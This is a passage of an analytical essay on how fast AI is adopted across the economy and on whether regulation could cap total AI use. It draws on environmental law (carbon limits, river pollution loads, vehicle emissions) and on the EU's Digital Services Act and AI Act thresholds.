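Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from this kind of evidence in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it is powerful but slow to transform the economy. New methods, such as language models, can appear suddenly, but people then have to build products from them and adopt those products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these stages has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

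Some 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Assuming that AI made each of those hours 25% more productive, it added between 0.125% and 0.875% to labour productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that adoption lags decades behind invention in areas where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as who is likely to commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that had already been diagnosed. Much useful knowledge is also unwritten,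 so each organisation has to learn for itself.

A machine that can do a job's central task may still not replace the worker. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

One argument for faster adoption is that AI needs no new wires or buildings, since people can use it on phones and computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that availability alone doesn't change people's habits. They also doubt that generative AI spread faster than personal computers did, after accounting for the price of a computer and how much people used each technology.

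Another reply is that their figures are old. If working hours with AI had grown as fast as requests per user in Google's Gemini app, which roughly tripled in the year to May 2026, people would now be using AI for 1.5% to 10.5% of working hours. On the same 25% assumption, productivity would have gained at most 2.6%. That would be a large gain for a technology only a few years old, but it would hardly transform the economy.

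Writers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in 2025 that many doctors already used general chatbots at work without waiting for an approved medical product. Rules that slow an organisation's purchases don't necessarily slow its staff's use of AI. Others argue that a firm could take on an AI able to do a whole job much as it would a new employee, with little need to redesign the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that prices would soften the shock, because work that machines can do becomes cheap and people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. This worked in past automation, when there were always many such tasks left.

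### Changes that need no reorganisation

Some changes have taken far less than 40 years. Stack Overflow lost nearly 99% of its monthly questions between 2022 and July 2026, because programmers could switch to a chatbot without anyone else changing anything. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel in which language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Authors who use chatbots can publish through a shop that already exists.

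Hiring can change quickly too, since leaving a post empty takes one decision. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to that of similar workers in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. Their update of August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, puts the gap at 19%.

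Other explanations for the gap are possible, including the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' heavy hiring in the years before. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affected all its staff equally, but a firm short of money might cut junior programmers first whether or not it used AI. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. That finding is compatible with the gap, because people aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. The Danish data give little reason to expect the same gap in every country.

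Using AI to cause harm may take less reorganising than using it to produce benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains from AI but may speed up the risks. A payment network produces value only when every part of it works, so improving one part helps little, but an attacker can stop the whole network by breaking one part. Attackers who use AI to break into a bank also don't have to wait for the bank to retrain its staff.

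Organisations' slowness therefore limits what they produce with AI much more than it limits how individuals use AI or how other people's use affects the organisations. In the small-claims example, the court's slowness did not restrain the claimants, and it caused a backlog.

### Whether AI could shorten the reorganising

AI might also speed up the redesign itself. Suppose a company needs 24 months to change how it works, ten of them for rewriting software and documents and 14 for training, negotiation and trial runs. If AI makes the rewriting ten times faster, the whole change takes 15 months, which is about 1.6 times as fast as before. The other 14 months of work now limit the pace. AI might speed up some of that work too, because a chatbot can answer a trainee's questions at any hour, but a trial run that has to cover a full tax year will still take a year.

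A little evidence suggests that better models can reduce how much users need to learn. Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains had not risen steadily at first, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Early users of automatic completion, whose underlying model stayed the same, didn't improve with practice. This suggests that the tool improved more than the people did, at least for a task that programmers can do alone.

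New companies, like the young industries that electrified first, can avoid much of the delay because they have no old system to replace. A start-up with five staff and many AI agents can organise its work around the agents from the first day. It still has to find customers and earn their trust, and it can replace only organisations that have competitors. Courts and tax offices can't go out of business, so they have to change from within.

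If AI improves faster than organisations adapt, the gap between what the technology can do and what firms do with it widens. Electric motors had been improving for decades before factories changed their layout to suit them, and American manufacturing then closed much of the gap in about ten years. Organisational limits on AI use can likewise ease quickly once enough firms have found a working design that others can copy.

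## Laws that limit each unit and laws that limit the total

A government can make every car cleaner and still end up with dirtier air if people drive enough extra miles. Environmental law therefore uses two kinds of limit. A rate-based limit applies to each unit of activity, such as the grams of a pollutant that a car may emit per mile. A mass-based limit caps the total that all sources together may emit, however many there are. A per-person limit on approvals resembles a rate-based limit because it restricts one factor in the four-factor formula and lets the others grow.

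### Pounds per megawatt-hour or total tons

In August 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon dioxide from existing power stations. Each state could choose the form of its target. EPA's *Components of the Clean Power Plan* lists a rate goal, in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and a mass goal, in total short tons (2,000 pounds each). EPA based both on national rates of 1,305 pounds per megawatt-hour for steam plants, most of which burn coal, and 771 for the more efficient type of gas plant.

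Suppose a state's steam plants generate 10 million megawatt-hours a year and emit 1,305 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or about 6.5 million tons in total. If demand rises by 20% and the same plants supply it, they can emit 7.8 million tons and still meet a rate-based target of 1,305 pounds. Under a mass-based target of 6.5 million tons, they would have to cut their emissions to about 1,090 pounds per megawatt-hour or generate less power.

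Trading would have widened the difference. Under a rate-based plan, a wind farm could earn a credit for each megawatt-hour it generated and sell it to a coal plant, which would count it as its own clean power. A coal plant that emitted 2,000 pounds per megawatt-hour and generated 1,000 megawatt-hours could meet the 1,305-pound rate by buying 533 credits, without burning any less coal. Total emissions would fall only if the wind power replaced coal power somewhere rather than meeting new demand. Under a mass-based plan, new clean power would count only by lowering emissions from the power stations' chimneys, according to EPA's *Key Topics and Issues* (2015).

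The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Clean Power Plan* (2015) quotes the agency's view that this part of the Clean Air Act lets companies "produce as much of a particular good as they desire" if the process is clean enough. EPA therefore left savings from customers using less electricity out of its targets. But states that wanted to rely on their own laws, such as renewable energy requirements, had to use a mass-based target so that EPA could be certain those measures were cutting emissions.

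A cap can also miss some sources. The basic mass goal covered only existing plants, so a company could have met new demand by building a plant outside the cap. EPA also offered a version with a "new source complement", which raised the total somewhat and included new plants. A cap on AI use that named today's companies would need a similar provision for companies founded later.

The plan never took effect. The US Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016 and ruled in 2022 that EPA had no authority to base limits on shifting generation from coal to cleaner sources. By 2019 the power industry's emissions were about a third below their 2005 level anyway, mainly because gas, wind and solar power had replaced coal. EPA had expected a 32% cut by 2030 with the plan in place. A national cap at that level would therefore not have required further cuts in 2019.

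### Daily loads for rivers

The Clean Water Act uses both kinds of limit in sequence. Factories and sewage works need permits that restrict what each may discharge. If a river still fails its quality standard after that, the state must calculate the most of each pollutant that the river can take, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the calculation as a sum:

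total maximum daily load = shares of point sources + shares of nonpoint sources + margin of safety

Point sources are those that need a permit, such as sewage works and large livestock farms. Nonpoint sources are everything else, including fertiliser that rain washes off fields and whatever enters the river naturally. Suppose a river can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state might give 40 to sewage works and 50 to nonpoint sources, and keep 10 in reserve because the calculation could be wrong. If a town builds another sewage works, its phosphorus has to fit within the 40, so adding sources can't raise the allowed total.

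The actual total can still exceed the allowed total. EPA and the states write the shares of point sources into permits, but for other sources they rely on rules, grants and voluntary action. According to EPA's archived page on *Total Maximum Daily Loads (303d)*, the loads are "not self-implementing". The states and EPA did not use the provision until lawsuits pushed them to.

In a similar scheme for AI, the few companies that run the largest models would be the point sources, since a regulator can license and inspect them. People who download a model and run it on their own computers would be more like the runoff from fields.

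### Miles driven and exhaust since 1970

Americans drove 1.1 trillion miles in 1970 and 2.87 trillion in 2002, according to *More Highways, More Pollution*, an advocacy report against building new roads. Mileage grew by a factor of 2.6, or about 3% a year. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on what a new vehicle may emit per mile, but not on how many miles people drive. By 2002, the average vehicle on the road had to emit about 62% less per mile than in 1970 to keep total emissions level.

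EPA's *On-road Sources*, a page archived in 2008, compares vehicles' emissions with their 1970 level and with an estimate of what they would have been without controls.

| Pollutant | Compared with 1970 | Compared with no controls |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | Less than half | About a fifth |
| Hydrocarbons | About a third | About a tenth |
| Fine particles | Just over half | About a fifth |
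| Nitrogen oxides | Higher | Less than half |

Emissions per mile fell faster than driving grew for the first three pollutants, but not for nitrogen oxides. A Federal Highway Administration page, *Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) and Vehicle Emissions*, reports that nitrogen oxide emissions rose 16% between 1970 and 1999, while driving grew roughly 2.5-fold. The average vehicle's emissions per mile had therefore fallen by a little over half, but they would have had to fall by about 60% to keep the total from rising. The increase came mainly from heavy vehicles and light trucks, a class that includes pickups and many sport utility vehicles.

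Tighter standards later caught up. New cars and pickup trucks now emit roughly 99% less of the common pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, than 1970 models did, according to EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*. Nitrogen oxides from all sources, including factories and power stations, fell 73% between 1990 and 2024, according to EPA's *Our Nation's Air* (2025). Emissions on the road fell more slowly than emissions from new models because the standards for new cars don't apply to the old ones people still drive.

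Carbon dioxide emissions from vehicles, by contrast, roughly doubled between 1970 and 2019. These emissions depend on how much fuel a vehicle burns, and a catalytic converter can't remove them. In federal highway statistics, the average vehicle's fuel economy rose from about 12 miles per gallon to about 18 over that period, but total driving nearly tripled to about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so fuel use roughly doubled. Congress had required better fuel economy since the 1970s to save oil, but the standard for new cars reached 27.5 miles per gallon in 1985 and was no higher in 2010, while people kept driving more. EPA didn't adopt its first carbon standards for cars until 2010.

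Lead is the one case where growth in driving didn't matter. EPA began to phase lead out of petrol in the 1970s, and the United States banned it after 1995. When the limit per gallon is zero, the total from petrol is zero however far people drive. Similarly, a rule that AI agents may never do a certain thing, such as launch a weapon, would set the total limit at zero for any number of users.

This record gives some support to a limit on each person, since the total falls when such a limit tightens faster than the numbers grow. But driving grew by only 3% a year, so a limit on approvals would have to tighten much faster than the exhaust standards did to keep up with the growth in ChatGPT's users.

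Drivers also gave up very little for cleaner air, because engineers made each mile cleaner and people could still drive as far as they liked. The equivalent for AI would be to make each action less harmful. A cap on approvals is closer to a limit on driving, which Mexico City tried in 1989. The city banned most cars from the roads on one weekday each week, set by the last digit of the number plate. The economist Lucas Davis found in 2008 that the ban had not improved the air, and that people had bought more cars, often old and dirty ones. The rule limited each car rather than each person, so people could get around it with a second car, just as they could get around a limit on each AI account with a second account.

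### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission must adjust that number if the population changes by 5%, under the article reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, lawmakers reasoned that scale gives a service more power to shape public debate and amplify risks.

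On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), making it the first chatbot to receive the label. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That is about three and a half times the threshold for the designation.

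OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks, such as harm to children, users' mental health and elections. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year, and researchers whom regulators have approved can request its data. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

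None of these duties caps the number of people who use ChatGPT or how much they use it. If the number of European users doubled, OpenAI would have the same duties. The DSA can still reduce use in particular cases. In 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU. A regulator could object in the same way to a feature that pushes users to approve more than they can read.

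The data could prove more useful than the audits, because researchers could try to obtain records showing how far users' decisions move together. How much they get may depend on what the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the figure of 159.1 million counts only people who use the search function, and that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. They think there is a case for including chat as a related system, but the Commission has not decided.

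The threshold applies to each service separately, so it doesn't measure society's total use either. Ten chatbots with 40 million users each could have 400 million users in total, though none would reach 45 million. If all ten ran on the same model, their answers could be as similar as a single chatbot's.

Even one service's users are hard to count. Stripchat, a pornography site, told the Commission that it had about 31 million monthly users in the EU, after removing people who left without going beyond the first page. The Commission thought the site had already excluded most of these visitors, and designated it under the Digital Services Act on a figure of about 62 million. Stripchat's owner later revised its own estimate for the period to about 37 million. In October 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the designation, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations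 Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The court found that the law prescribes no method of counting and that the Commission may reject a company's figure if it gives sufficient reasons. A cap on users would make such disputes more common, since every company near its cap would gain from a lower count.

### Reach in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A model could meet that test before anyone used it. The Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold, based on criteria listed in an annex. Most of the criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test scores, but two concern its reach. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure. The other is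 the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Counting business users partly closes the gap in the DSA's threshold. If ten companies build chatbots on one model, all ten count towards that model's reach.

Developers of these models have to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. These duties come on top of those in the DSA, as Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes. They don't limit total use either, so a company that meets them may serve as many people as it can.

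### Tons add up, and AI actions don't

A cap on emissions is possible because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. AI actions have no such common unit. Under a cap of a billion actions a day, correcting a spelling mistake and emptying a bank account would each count as one action, so the cap would allow a billion of either.

Even pollution is hard to add up across different substances. The EPA reports that the combined emissions of six common pollutants fell 79% between 1970 and 2024. That total adds them by weight, so a ton of lead counts the same as a ton of carbon monoxide, though lead is far more poisonous. The Clean Water Act avoids the problem by setting a separate maximum load for each pollutant. Climate agreements convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents, but the result depends on the period they choose. A ton of methane equals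 roughly 28 tons of carbon dioxide over a century and roughly 80 over 20 years.

Regulators could agree on a similar conversion for AI, but the DSA's risk reports suggest that this would be difficult. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that TikTok, Bing, Shein and others had changed how they score risks, so it is hard to compare one year with the next. The scores can also be doubtful. The online marketplace AliExpress rated its risk of fraud as "very low", but its auditor found that it had not shown that its safeguards were effective enough.

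Computing power can be added up, but a limit on it would apply equally to a harmless poem and a fraudulent invoice of the same length.

Emissions are also an unwanted by-product, whereas people mostly want what AI does for them. A power company that meets its cap by building wind farms can still sell as much electricity as before. A cap on AI actions would prevent useful actions along with harmful ones.

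A total limit is easiest to define for one institution and one kind of action. The small-claims court can handle a limited number of claims, much as a river can absorb a limited amount of phosphorus, and the clerks can count the claims exactly. A cap at the court's capacity would prevent the backlog, but the court would turn away 300 people with honest claims each day.
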